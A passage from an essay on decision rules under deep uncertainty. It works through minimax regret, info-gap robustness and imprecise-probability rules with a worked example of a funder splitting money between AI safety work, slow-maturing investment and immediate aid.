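| Slow-maturing investment | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Immediate aid | 45 | 95 | 95 |
| Locked fund | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A funder who can pay for only one programme now switches from aid to slow investment, which previously scored worst of the three. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could game this effect when a planner chooses between their projects. In the example, a supporter of slow investment could win the grant by proposing the locked fund, without expecting anyone to pay for that fund.

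The new choice, slow investment, is also hard to defend because it no longer has the highest expected value at any value of p. The locked fund beats it whenever p is below 0.875, and safety beats it whenever p is above 0.4. Splitting the budget equally between safety and the locked fund would yield 50 or 85, compared with 10 or 80 for slow investment. If the funder can split the budget, minimax regret drops slow investment and gives about 43% to safety and 57% to the locked fund, so aid loses its whole share.

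A new option can change the regrets of the others only if it beats all of them in at least one state. An option that scores 30 if AI arrives early and 60 if it arrives late would leave the other regrets unchanged, because safety does better early and slow investment does better late. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls this weaker condition independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that it rules out the decoy effect, where people switch between two products because a seller has added a clearly inferior third one. So anyone who adds an option to manipulate the rule has to claim that it beats every other option for at least one arrival date, and the funder can examine that claim.

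The problem remains even if the funder has partial information about the probabilities. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player, Ida, believes there is at least a 25% chance that her opponent will make a certain move. If she minimises her largest expected regret, she is indifferent between three of her four actions. But if one of those three becomes unavailable, only one of the other two remains acceptable. This would never happen if she maximised her lowest expected payoff instead.

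With three dates, minimax regret can produce cyclic preferences when options are compared in pairs, a possibility that Anderson and Zachary mention. Suppose programme X yields 20, 10 and 0 for arrivals in 2030, 2050 and 2070, Y yields 0, 20 and 10, and Z yields 10, 0 and 20. When the funder compares only X and Y, the largest regret is 10 for X and 20 for Y, so the rule selects X. By the same calculation, it selects Y over Z and Z over X. A board that compared proposals two at a time could therefore choose any of the three, depending on the order of the comparisons.

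### Very large stakes

A single extreme payoff can also dominate a minimax regret calculation. Suppose the funder comes to believe that safety work could prevent human extinction, and raises safety's early payoff from 100 to 10,000. Any other programme now has an early regret of more than 9,900, while safety's largest regret is still 60. The split becomes 99.4% safety and 0.6% slow investment. Minimax regret doesn't use the probability of early arrival, so the split would be the same if that probability were one in a million.

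This is less damaging than it sounds for the arrival of transformative AI, because with a payoff of 10,000, expected value also puts everything into safety for any p above about 0.6%, far below the defensible range. The two rules would disagree only about a much less likely state. If its probability were one in a million, expected value would put everything into slow investment, while minimax regret would still put 99.4% into safety. The rule becomes dangerous when someone adds a far-fetched scenario with enormous stakes to the list. A funder who uses expected value can give the scenario a tiny probability, but one who uses minimax regret has to either leave it out or let it dominate the allocation.

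Anderson and Zachary make a related criticism of minimax rules in general. Planners adopt these rules to avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities, but may end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Anderson and Zachary show that if a decision consists of n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. A split between three programmes has two free quantities, since the third share is whatever remains, so even if an analyst lists 50 arrival dates, at most three of them determine the split.

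### What the axioms settle

Decision theorists have mostly argued about these rules using axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable way of choosing should meet. Savage's own axioms lead to expected value. Anderson and Zachary sum up the later research by saying that any rule that doesn't imply probabilities for the scenarios will sometimes break an axiom that might seem rational.

Milnor's RAND memorandum *Games Against Nature* (1951) is an early axiomatic comparison of the rules for choosing without probabilities. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz had already used axioms to characterise a rule of his own, and credited the axioms to a discussion paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff.

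Chernoff published the best-known objection to minimax regret in 1954. He described a case like the locked fund, in which the rule selects one of four strategies, but selects a different one when a strategy it had rejected becomes unavailable. He felt that an undesirable strategy shouldn't influence the choice among the others. Manski notes that Chernoff relied on intuition alone and didn't explain why a reasonable rule must always meet this condition.

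*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) gives a set of axioms that only minimax regret satisfies. Stoye replaces full independence with two weaker conditions. Adding an option that isn't chosen must not change the choice if no option's payoff depends on the state, or if the new option is never strictly the best. Stoye also treats failures of full independence as the observable sign that a person perceives ambiguity. On this view, switching from safety to aid when slow investment is added to the list isn't necessarily a mistake, but it shows that the funder doesn't have a single probability in mind.

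A funder with forecasts will probably find a different axiom, symmetry, harder to accept. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) reports that symmetry distinguishes minimax regret without probabilities from related rules. Roughly, it requires the funder to treat the states as interchangeable. Someone who accepts a range of 10% to 50% for early arrival already believes that late arrival is at least as likely, but can't take that belief into account under symmetry. The condition is better suited to a funder who knows nothing about the date.

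The axioms also don't justify measuring each option's distance from the best one. *Maximin Safety* studies a rule that measures how far each option is above the *worst* one available, and picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. Its axioms match those of minimax regret, except that options that are never the worst, rather than never the best, must not affect the choice. With one programme to fund, this rule also picks aid. With a divisible budget, it gives about 86% to aid and 14% to slow investment. Both rules put most of the money into aid, but minimax regret hedges with safety work and this rule hedges with slow investment. People who find both sets of axioms reasonable have no obvious way to choose between the two rules.

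### Manski's defence of minimax regret

Manski thinks that breaking an axiom matters only if it makes people worse off. He follows the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that nobody can judge a rule by its consistency without looking at the context of the decision. Manski argues that minimax regret does well by this test. When it picks a single option, no other option dominates that option, so the failure of independence doesn't lead the funder to accept something plainly inferior.

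The locked fund shows how much this guarantee depends on which options are listed. Among the four whole programmes, slow investment was the minimax-regret choice. No single programme dominates it, but a half-and-half split does. Manski's defence holds there only if the funder counts every possible split as an option. Foundations can usually do this, but a government that has to choose one site for a laboratory can't, so the defence is weaker for that kind of decision.

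His positive argument is that largest regret measures what the funder loses by not knowing the true state. Dominitz and Manski describe it as the maximum distance from optimality across states. Without defending a forecast, a board that chooses 25% safety and 75% aid can tell its donors that, if the payoffs are right, its decision will fall at most 33.75 units short of the best one, whichever of the two dates is correct. This argument also helps explain why the added option matters. If AI arrives late and a programme worth 150 was available, a funder who chose aid missed more than it would have without that programme.

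Measuring performance by regret may be most useful for a board whose members disagree. If one trustee is certain that AI will arrive early and another is certain that it will arrive late, each regret is the loss that one of them expects from the joint decision. With a split of 25% and 75%, both expect the same loss, which seems fair between two people. But the split would be the same even if nine trustees out of ten expected a late arrival and had much better evidence than the tenth.

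## How wrong can the forecast be before the ranking changes? Info-gap analysis

Expected value relies completely on the forecast, and minimax regret ignores it. Info-gap analysis starts from a forecast but doesn't assume it is right. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the method for people who have some information but don't know how wrong it might be.

### The three parts of the method

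According to Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, an analyst has to supply a model, a requirement and a description of the uncertainty. For the three-programme table, these are:

- **Model of payoffs:** the expected value of each programme, which is 20 + 80p for safety work, 80 − 70p for slow investment and 55 for aid.
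- **Performance requirement:** the lowest expected value the funder would accept, called r.
- **Error ranges:** a best estimate of p, here 0.6, surrounded by wider and wider ranges. An error of up to h means that p could be anywhere from 0.6 − h to 0.6 + h, as long as it stays between 0 and 1.

The estimate of 0.6 is the high figure worked out earlier from the AI Futures Project's forecast, with no chance of a slowdown.

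The error ranges must satisfy contraction, meaning that the range contains only the estimate when h is zero, and nesting, meaning that each larger range includes all the smaller ones (Ben-Haim 2009, *Info-Gap Forecasting and the Advantage of Sub-Optimal Models*). The funder never has to say how large h really is. In an ordinary sensitivity test, by contrast, the analyst chooses the range in advance and learns nothing about errors outside it.

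### Robustness in the three-programme table

A programme's robustness is the largest h at which it still meets the requirement for every probability in the range:

robustness = the largest h for which (lowest expected value when p is within h of 0.6) ≥ r

Safety work does worst at the lowest probability in the range, 0.6 − h, where its expected value is 68 − 80h. It therefore meets the requirement r as long as h is at most (68 − r)/80. Aid is worth 55 at any probability, so it meets any requirement up to 55 and none above that, regardless of h. Slow investment does worse as the probability of early arrival rises. It is worth 38 at the estimate, so it fails any requirement above 38, and for lower requirements its robustness is (38 − r)/70.

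| Requirement | Safety | Slow investment | Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.475 | 0.11 | Any error |
| 50 | 0.225 | Fails | Any error |
| 55 | 0.1625 | Fails | Any error |
| 60 | 0.10 | Fails | Fails |
| 68 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

On a graph of robustness against the requirement, the lines for safety and aid cross at 55. A funder who requires 55 or less should choose aid, and one who requires more than 55 and up to 68 should choose safety. No programme meets a requirement above 68, even at the best estimate, so a funder who wants more than that has to accept less or look for another programme.

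The expected value that made safety look best, 68, has no robustness, since any fall in p would bring the result below it. Ben-Haim treats this as a general property of predictions. The funder can gain some robustness by requiring less. Each 8-unit reduction in the requirement allows another 10 percentage points of error in p before safety falls short.

The protection covers only the expected value. A funder who requires an expected value of 60 and chooses safety will still get only 20 if AI arrives late, even if the estimate of 0.6 was exactly right. If the funder needed an actual payoff of 60, safety would provide it if AI arrived early and slow investment would provide it if AI arrived late, so the choice would depend on which date was more likely.

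Regan and colleagues apply the method to the Sumatran rhinoceros. In the 1980s, conservationists had used expected value to compare ways of saving the species, and captive breeding came out best. When they tried it, rhino numbers didn't increase, and capturing wild animals harmed some populations. Regan and colleagues built a simplified version of the decision with their own illustrative figures. The payoff is the probability that the population survives for 30 years. At the best estimates, this probability is 0.195 for captive breeding, 0.14 for a new reserve and 0.095 for moving animals elsewhere.

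Captive breeding is the most robust option at a requirement of 0.12, but the reserve is the most robust at 0.07. Almost half of captive breeding's expected value comes from the case where poaching is the main threat, which has a probability of only 0.1, so errors in the estimates for that case can lower the expected value a lot. Regan and colleagues say the real programme may have failed because of wrong estimates, threats missing from the list or simply bad luck, so its failure doesn't show that an info-gap analysis would have done better.

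### Opportuneness

Errors in a forecast can also help. Ben-Haim's measure, opportuneness, is the smallest error that would make a hoped-for result possible, so a lower number is better. Suppose the funder would regard an expected value of 80 as a windfall. Safety would reach it if p were 0.75, an error of 0.15. Slow investment would reach it only if p were 0, an error of 0.6, and aid would not reach it at any value of p.

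In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) suggests using opportuneness to choose between options that are about equally robust. This is useful when the funder can split the budget. If a share s goes to safety and the rest to aid, the expected value can't fall below 55 − 35s, its level when p is 0. A funder who requires at least 50 can therefore give safety up to one seventh of the budget and still get it, however wrong the forecast is.

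All these splits are equally robust, but the more a split gives to safety work, the smaller the forecast error needed to reach any given windfall. The tie-break therefore selects 14% for safety and 86% for aid. With a requirement of 46.25, the same procedure would select the minimax-regret split of 25% and 75%, but info-gap analysis gives no reason to choose that requirement over others.

### How a funder could justify a requirement

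Ben-Haim's method is a form of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for seeking a good enough result instead of the best one. Some decisions come with a natural standard. Ben-Haim mentions a regulator that allows less than one failure per million per year, and the owner of a firm who at first wants it to last as long as possible but would be satisfied with confidence that it will last another 40 years. Integration and Implementation Insights (2019) recommends identifying the essential outcomes and then choosing the option that secures them most robustly.

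A funder might have such a standard if the benefits disappear below some level. For example, a vaccination campaign may need to reach a certain share of children to stop a disease from spreading, and a research institute may need a minimum number of staff. When funders choose between causes, the good the money could do elsewhere is probably a more useful benchmark. With aid as the benchmark, r is 55 and safety's robustness is 0.1625, the distance from 0.6 to the break-even probability of 0.4375 found earlier.

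Under this rule, a small change in the benchmark can also move the whole budget from aid to safety. A funder who wants a programme at least as good as aid should choose aid, because it is certain to meet that requirement, but one who wants a programme even slightly better than aid should choose safety.

A more basic difficulty is that someone trying to do as much good as possible has no obvious reason to treat 55 as a boundary. For them, a fall in expected value from 56 to 54 is no worse than a fall from 66 to 64. Ben-Haim gives the example of stockbrokers, who may promise to maximise their clients' wealth but need only to beat other brokers. This suits the brokers, but their clients would still prefer more money. A foundation's board could similarly make the mistake of setting a requirement that protects its own reputation.

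Regan and colleagues say the funder can look at the trade-off between robustness and performance before choosing a requirement. That gives a board more information, but it also lets a trustee who already prefers safety work argue for a requirement of 56, or one who prefers aid argue for 54. The board could prevent this by agreeing on the requirement before anyone calculates the robustness.

### Errors in the median arrival year

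Forecasters often publish a median year instead of the probability of arrival by a particular date. To test the effect of an error in the median, the funder needs a programme's payoff for every possible arrival year and a curve showing how probable each year is. The funder then slides the curve up to h years earlier or later and recalculates the average payoff at each position. A programme's robustness is the largest h at which the lowest of these averages still meets the requirement.

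The three-programme table is enough for a rough info-gap analysis. Suppose that from the start of 2027, AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. If the median arrival date is M years after the start of 2027, the probability of arrival within five years, by the end of 2031, is 1 − 2^(−5/M). A probability of 0.6 then corresponds to a median in late 2030, and a later median makes safety work less valuable.

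| Requirement for safety | Lowest acceptable p | Latest acceptable median | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.50 | End of 2031 | 1.2 years |
| 55 | 0.4375 | Start of 2033 | 2.2 years |
| 40 | 0.25 | Start of 2039 | 8.3 years |

Safety beats aid only if the median arrival date is at most about two years later than the estimate. The calculation probably understates safety's robustness, because it gives an arrival in 2035 the same payoffs as one in 2070. It also assumes that the curve has the right shape and only its position is wrong. Two forecasters with the same median can disagree about how likely arrival is in the next five years, which matter most for safety work.

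Forecast errors may be more likely in one direction than the other. In a 2009 paper, Ben-Haim considers forecasts of the European Central Bank's interest rate just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when there were reasons to expect a change that the data didn't yet show. He proves that in such cases a forecast deliberately moved away from the best fit to past data can be more robust than the best fit.

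The same reasoning applies to a funder who has a median forecast of 2038, suspects that the true median is earlier, and needs a plan aimed within four years of it. A plan aimed at 2038 is close enough if the forecast is up to four years too late, while one aimed at 2035 is close enough if the forecast is correct or up to seven years too late. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's capabilities, which gives some support to planning for a slightly earlier date. But if the true median were 2041, only the plan aimed at 2038 would be close enough.

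### The charge that the method is local

Moshe Sniedovich has argued since 2006 that info-gap analysis is unsuitable for deep uncertainty. *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022) mainly objects that the analysis is local. It starts at the estimate, widens the range until the requirement fails, and ignores anything further away. Under deep uncertainty the estimate could be a wild guess, so we have no reason to expect the truth to be near it. An option can be very robust around the estimate but perform badly across most other possibilities.

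Repeating the calculation with other estimates of p shows how much this matters for the funder.

| Best estimate of p | Choice if r is 50 | Choice if r is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Aid, robust to any error | Slow investment, robust to 0.09 |
| 0.4 | Aid, robust to any error | No programme qualifies |
| 0.6 | Aid, robust to any error | Safety, robust to 0.10 |

Suppose one funder starts from Ord's 0.2 and another from 0.6, and both require 60. They choose opposite programmes, each with a margin of about 10 percentage points. Their estimates are 40 points apart, so each funder's forecast lies far outside the other's margin.

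Ben-Haim replies that using the analyst's estimate as a starting point doesn't make the method local. If the robustness is large, the analyst can be confident over a wide area around the estimate, and if it is small, only close to it. This answers the objection well when the requirement is 50, because aid meets it whatever the forecast. When the requirement is 60, the small margins give both funders reason not to trust their choices, but they don't help either funder choose between safety and slow investment, because that depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

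A more ambitious defence is that the more robust option is often also more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. Ben-Haim shows this for a choice between a familiar option with a known result, like aid here, and a promising but uncertain one, like safety. Aid is certain to meet any requirement up to 55 and certain to miss any higher one, so safety can't be more likely to succeed in the first case or less likely in the second.

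The argument is weaker when safety is compared with slow investment, since the value of both depends on the forecast. With an estimate of 0.6 and a requirement of 40, safety has a robustness of 0.35 and slow investment fails to meet the requirement. But if the true probability is 0.2, safety is worth 36 and slow investment is worth 66, so safety misses the requirement despite its greater robustness, while slow investment meets it. Ben-Haim's 2009 theorem linking robustness to success requires the error ranges to match how errors are actually distributed. A funder can't check this condition for a forecast of an event that has never happened.

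### Whether info-gap analysis is maximin under another name

Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, also argues that the robustness calculation is a simple case of Abraham Wald's maximin. Suppose the funder chooses a programme together with an error range of size h. The worst-case score for that pair is h if the programme meets the requirement everywhere in the range, and zero otherwise. Choosing the pair with the highest worst-case score is maximin, and it gives the same answer as choosing the most robust programme. Sniedovich adds that engineers and mathematicians have long used the same measure under the name "radius of stability", usually to study small disturbances.

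Ben-Haim answers that the two methods address different questions. Maximin is about how bad the worst case is, so the analyst must be able to specify that case. Info-gap analysis is about how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable, which the analyst can work out without knowing how large the error could be.

Both seem to be right. The mathematical equivalence holds, but maximin applied directly to the payoffs in the table always selects aid, whereas info-gap analysis selects safety when the estimate is 0.6 and the requirement is 60. The equivalence matters more for who deserves credit than for how to spend the money. Andrew Gelman's blog (2009) quoted a researcher who had published info-gap papers and had come to suspect that the method was a variant of existing ones, though it can still be useful even if that is true.

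### What ecologists and risk analysts made of it

Ecologists adopted info-gap analysis enthusiastically, and some later became more cautious. Sniedovich (2008), in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, quotes a defence by Mark Burgman, who had worked on the rhino analysis. Burgman argued that people eventually have to commit to a reserve or a fence, and then they want to know how far the estimate behind that decision can be wrong. Sniedovich replied that ecologists were instead using the method to *find* robust decisions under severe uncertainty, which a search around one estimate can't do.

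Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed the ecological work and advised against using the method by default. They raised four concerns, which Sniedovich quotes. Two of them, sensitivity to the initial estimate and the local nature of the analysis, are close to Sniedovich's own. The other two are that analysts choose the form of the error ranges arbitrarily and introduce judgements of plausibility without a proper basis.

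The form of the error ranges can change the funder's choice. So far, only the probability could be wrong, but Regan and colleagues let every probability and payoff be wrong by up to the same percentage. If the funder does this with an estimate of 0.6, aid is no longer certain to be worth 55. Aid still meets a requirement of 50 with errors of up to about 9%, and safety with errors of up to about 19%, so the funder should now choose safety. The requirement below which aid is more robust falls from 55 to about 33. Equal percentage errors are also hard to justify here, since charities can measure the effects of bed nets much better than anyone can measure the effects of AI safety work.

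To decide whether a given robustness is enough, the funder has to judge how plausible larger errors are. A margin of 0.1625 is reassuring only if larger errors are unlikely, and the method doesn't use any information about that. Ben-Haim accepts that the analyst must judge whether the robustness is large. Hayes and colleagues object that such judgements conflict with the method's assumption that nobody can say how likely the errors are.

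Risk analysts have continued to debate the method. In 2012 one issue of the journal *Risk Analysis* carried a defence by Ben-Haim, another attack by Sniedovich, and *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* by Hall, Lempert and colleagues. Hall and colleagues treated info-gap analysis and robust decision making as two widely used approaches to robustness, and applied both to greenhouse gas emissions paths in a case where the climate might respond abruptly beyond an unknown threshold.

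### Which objections matter for AI forecasts

Forecasts range from 2027 to after 2050, so the objection that info-gap analysis is too local is serious for an ambitious funder. In the rough calculation, safety work beats aid only if the median is no later than the start of 2033. Ord's median is 2038, and the LEAP experts' median, for a stricter milestone, is later still. A funder who requires more than 55 is therefore choosing safety because of the estimate, even if the choice has a small positive robustness.

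The criticism is weak when the requirement is modest, because aid meets such a requirement whatever the probability. But the funder could have learned this from the payoffs alone, without an estimate or error ranges. The arbitrary choice of error ranges is a problem in both cases, because aid loses its advantage at a requirement of 50 once the payoffs can also be wrong.

Burgman's limited use of the method is easier to defend. A board that has already chosen safety work can record that, if the payoffs are right, safety work is no longer the best choice when the probability of early arrival falls below 0.4375. It can then compare each new forecast with that threshold, including forecasts by people who disagree with its original forecast.

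## When forecasters disagree: using a range of probabilities

Info-gap analysis starts from a single best estimate, which a board may not have if its trustees trust different forecasters. Suppose half the trustees accept a 30% probability of early arrival and half accept 70%. The 70% figure is outside the range of 10% to 50% defended earlier, but it makes the differences between the rules easy to see. The board can keep the whole range from 30% to 70% and calculate each programme's value across it.

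### Building a credal set

A range like this is a simple credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold exact opinions. When new evidence arrives, every member updates in the usual way, and the committee's new position is the set of their updated opinions.

To build a credal set from rival forecasts, the board first has to convert them to the same milestone and year. Otherwise part of the range will come from differences in definition. It then discards any forecast that the evidence rules out and keeps the rest. The philosopher Isaac Levi, an early advocate of this approach, argued that the set should also contain every mixture of its members. A board with forecasts of 30% and 70% would then also include 40% and 50%.

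With two arrival dates, each forecast is one number and the set is a range for p. With more dates, each forecast is a whole distribution, and a board that records only the highest and lowest probability of each date loses information. Suppose one forecaster gives 30% to 2030, another gives 70%, and both split the rest equally between 2050 and 2070. Each later date then has a range of 15% to 35%. These ranges allow 35% for 2050 and 15% for 2070, although both forecasters think the two dates equally likely.

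Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, quotes a defence of imprecision by the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce argued that when evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, people should refrain from giving exact probabilities rather than spread their probability evenly over the possibilities. On this view, even someone with unlimited computing power would have no grounds for choosing 47% over 52%. Elga's example is a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see what exact probability anyone should give to the next object being toothpaste. The evidence about AI is better, since it includes measured trends, but it still seems compatible with a range of probabilities.

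Credal sets can also explain choices that exact probabilities can't. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "blue or yellow" rather than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution explains both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires it to be less likely. If the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3, both choices favour the bet with known odds.

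### What averaging loses

Averaging the forecasts would be simpler, but it would discard information about how much they disagree. Forecasts of 30% and 70% have the same average, 50%, as forecasts of 49% and 51%. At 50%, safety has the highest expected value, 60. But a board has a much better reason to choose safety if its forecasts are 49% and 51%, because both favour it, whereas a forecast of 30% favours slow investment.

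The funder's best choice can also depend on how the forecasts are averaged. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes logarithmic pooling as a way to combine experts who have studied the same evidence. For two equally trusted forecasts of a yes-or-no event, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of the two forecasts' odds. If the forecasts are 10% and 65%, a simple average gives 37.5% and the funder should choose aid, but logarithmic pooling gives about 31% and the funder should choose slow investment.

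One clear advantage of logarithmic pooling is that a board gets the same result whether it pools the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose the forecasters at 30% and 70% both learn something that is four times as likely if AI will arrive early as if it will not. With logarithmic pooling, the board gets 80% in either order. With simple averaging, it gets 80% if it averages first and about 77% if it updates first.

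Simple averaging can create a link between events that every forecaster considers unrelated. In an example using arithmetic from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one forecaster gives a probability of 1/3 to early arrival and 1/3 to a new malaria vaccine passing its trial. The other gives 2/3 to each, and both consider the two events independent. The averaged probability is 1/2 for each event, but 5/18 for both together instead of 1/4. Under the averaged forecast, early arrival therefore raises the probability that the vaccine passes its trial, which neither forecaster believes.

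Compromise is harder still if the trustees disagree about the payoffs as well as the date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish showed in 1989 that no single set of probabilities and values is sure to respect every preference that all members of such a group share, unless the group adopts one member's probabilities and values.

The board could try to improve the average by giving more weight to the forecasters it trusts more. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people are often just as unsure about the weights. They could name a single number if they had to, but that doesn't make it a better description of what they know than a range. This argument seems right when forecasters have no track record. It is weaker for AI forecasters, because the board can at least check how well they did on short-term questions.

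### Rules for choosing with a range

The table below gives the expected values of the three programmes at each end of the range. The last column gives each programme's largest shortfall, the most its expected value can fall below that of the best programme at the same probability.

| Programme | If p is 30% | If p is 70% | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent AI safety work | 44 | 76 | 15 |
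| Slow-maturing investment | 59 | 31 | 45 |
| Immediate aid | 55 | 55 | 21 |

A cautious board can pick the programme whose lowest expected value is highest. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed one version of this worst-case rule in 1982, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler another in 1989. Here the rule picks aid, whose lowest expected value is 55, compared with 44 and 31 for the others. Unlike maximin, the rule uses the forecasts. If they ranged from 45% to 70%, safety's lowest expected value would be 56 and the rule would pick safety, while maximin would still pick aid. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) accepts that this much pessimism may be rationally permissible but doubts that it is rationally required.

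Hurwicz's criterion is less pessimistic. The board chooses a weight, a, for the best case and gives the remaining weight to the worst case. Safety then scores 44 + 32a, slow investment 31 + 28a and aid 55, so the board should choose aid if a is below about 0.34 and safety if it is higher. Slow investment never scores highest, even though it is the best programme when p is near 30%. This happens because the scores correspond to different probabilities for different programmes. When a is 0.25, for example, safety gets its value at p = 40%, while slow investment gets its value at p = 60%.

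With equal weights, the criterion gives the same scores here as using the midpoint of the range, 50%. Elga thinks a midpoint rule defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to support a belief of exactly 50%, it would be strange if people had to bet as though they held that belief.

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the set. Slow investment is best below about 36%, safety is best above about 44% and aid is best in between, so the rule permits all three. It still excludes some choices, such as an equal split between safety and slow investment as a compromise between the two groups of trustees. That split is worth only 51.5 to 53.5, and aid is worth more throughout the range, so neither group should support it.

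Without Levi's requirement that the set include mixtures of its probabilities, the set could contain only 30% and 70%. Aid wouldn't be best at either probability, so E-admissibility would exclude it. Yet the rule would permit aid if the only alternative were safety, or if the only alternative were slow investment. Mogensen counts this kind of dependence on the list of options against the rule.

The statistician Peter Walley's rule, maximality, is more permissive than E-admissibility. It excludes an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the set. It permits all three programmes, whether or not the set contains the values between 30% and 70%. If aid were worth only 50, safety would beat it when p is above 37.5%, and slow investment would beat it when p is below about 43%. Aid would never be the best programme, so E-admissibility would exclude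 it. Maximality would still permit it, because neither alternative beats it throughout the range. If the board could split the budget, however, an equal split between safety and slow investment would beat aid throughout the range, and maximality would exclude aid.

Mogensen regards maximality as plausible partly because it doesn't impose a preference where the evidence supports none. It also permits the choices people commonly make in Ellsberg's urn example, which E-admissibility forbids.

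A board can also apply minimax regret to expected values, measuring how far each choice falls short of the best available. If it can fund only one programme, it should choose safety, whose largest shortfall is 15. If it puts a share s into safety and the rest into aid, the shortfall is 4 + 11s when p is 30% and 21 − 21s when p is 70%. The two are equal when s is about 53%, so the board should give 53% to safety and 47% to aid. The largest shortfall is then 9.8, and adding slow investment can't reduce it. Safety's share under minimax regret was only 25% without any forecast, so even a range this wide changes the allocation substantially.

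If new evidence narrowed the range to 45–70%, safety would be worth 56 to 76, aid 55 and slow investment at most 48.5. Safety would then be the best choice under every rule above that uses the range, so the trustees could agree on it even if their forecasts still differed.

### Refusing a certain gain

Elga mainly objects that people with imprecise probabilities may turn down a certain gain. His example uses two bets, which can be restated as grants. Grant A does 15 units of good if AI arrives late and 10 units of harm if it arrives early. Grant B does 15 units of good if AI arrives early and 10 units of harm if it arrives late. Someone offers the board Grant A and then immediately offers Grant B.

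Each grant's expected value ranges from −2.5 to 7.5, so a permissive rule lets the board refuse A and then refuse B, even though the two grants together do 5 units of good whatever the date. A board with an exact probability would never refuse both, because A is worth accepting when p is below 60% and B when p is above 40%.

Elga originally thought that the worst-case rule had the same fault, but withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule by assuming that people plan ahead. A board that has accepted A will also accept B, because adding B turns a possible loss into a certain gain, but it will refuse B if it has refused A, because B alone is risky. The board foresees this and so accepts A. If it didn't know that B was coming, it would refuse both.

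Bradley and Steele (2014) instead defend permissive rules, which allow people to refuse both bets but don't require it. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, they argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Levi also accepted that refusing both bets is permissible. Elga finds this absurd but admits he has no further argument against it.

A foundation can avoid this problem by comparing whole budgets instead of voting on grants one at a time. The options then include funding both, which beats funding neither by 5 at every probability, so all the rules exclude funding neither. Comparing budgets doesn't help with proposals that nobody could have foreseen.

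### When evidence widens the range

Evidence can make a range wider, an effect that philosophers call dilation. Roger White's best-known example, adapted here to arrival dates, uses a fair coin. Someone who knows the date writes the true answer, "early" or "late", on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. They paint over the marks that show which side is heads, then toss the coin. The board sees the word "early", so the coin has landed heads if AI will arrive early and tails if it won't. The probability of heads was exactly 50% before the toss, but now it equals the probability of early arrival, which ranges from 30% to 70%. The range would have been the same if the coin had shown "late".

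White thinks this shows a problem with imprecise probabilities. If the board knows that its range for heads will soon be 30% to 70% whatever it sees, it should apparently have that range already, yet it knows the coin is fair. Joyce and others reply that the two possible later states differ. After "early", heads goes with an early arrival, and after "late" it goes with a late one, but the range for heads alone doesn't record this. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that Joyce's account leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the Reflection Principle, which is roughly the principle that people's current beliefs should match the ones they expect to have later.

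Dilation can also affect decisions. Suppose the board can take a bet that gains 12 if the coin has landed heads and loses 10 if it has landed tails. Before anyone looks at the coin, the bet has an expected value of 1. Afterwards its lowest expected value is −3.4, so a board that follows the worst-case rule would decline the bet and get nothing. That board should therefore be willing to pay half a unit not to look. Elga mentions paying to avoid relevant information as a known oddity of the rule.

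Dilation looks less strange in more ordinary cases. Suppose two forecasters both give 50% to early arrival, and then a leading AI company postpones training its next model. One expects a delay and drops to 40%, while the other takes the postponement as a sign that the company is close to something dangerous and rises to 60%. Neither is unreasonable, and the wider range correctly shows the board that its forecasters now disagree, which the average would have hidden because it is still 50%.

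A board can also start with a range that is too wide to be useful. If p could be anything from 0 to 100%, including both ends, ordinary evidence never narrows the range. Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and pointed out that people who start from a slightly narrower range can learn. Evidence four times as likely under early arrival as under late arrival would move the board's range from 30%–70% to 63%–90%. E-admissibility and maximality would then both permit only the safety programme.

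### Where the range should end

Anyone who rejects 50% as falsely exact has to explain why a range with exact endpoints of 30% and 70% is any better. DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints are partly arbitrary, but argues that the range is still less arbitrary than a single number. Lyon (2017) explores credal sets with fuzzy boundaries, so that a probability can belong to the set to some degree.

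Fuzzy boundaries may describe the trustees' beliefs better, but the board still has to decide which programmes to exclude. Under E-admissibility, raising the lower end of the range from 35% to 36% removes slow investment from the permitted list, and raising it to 44% removes aid as well.

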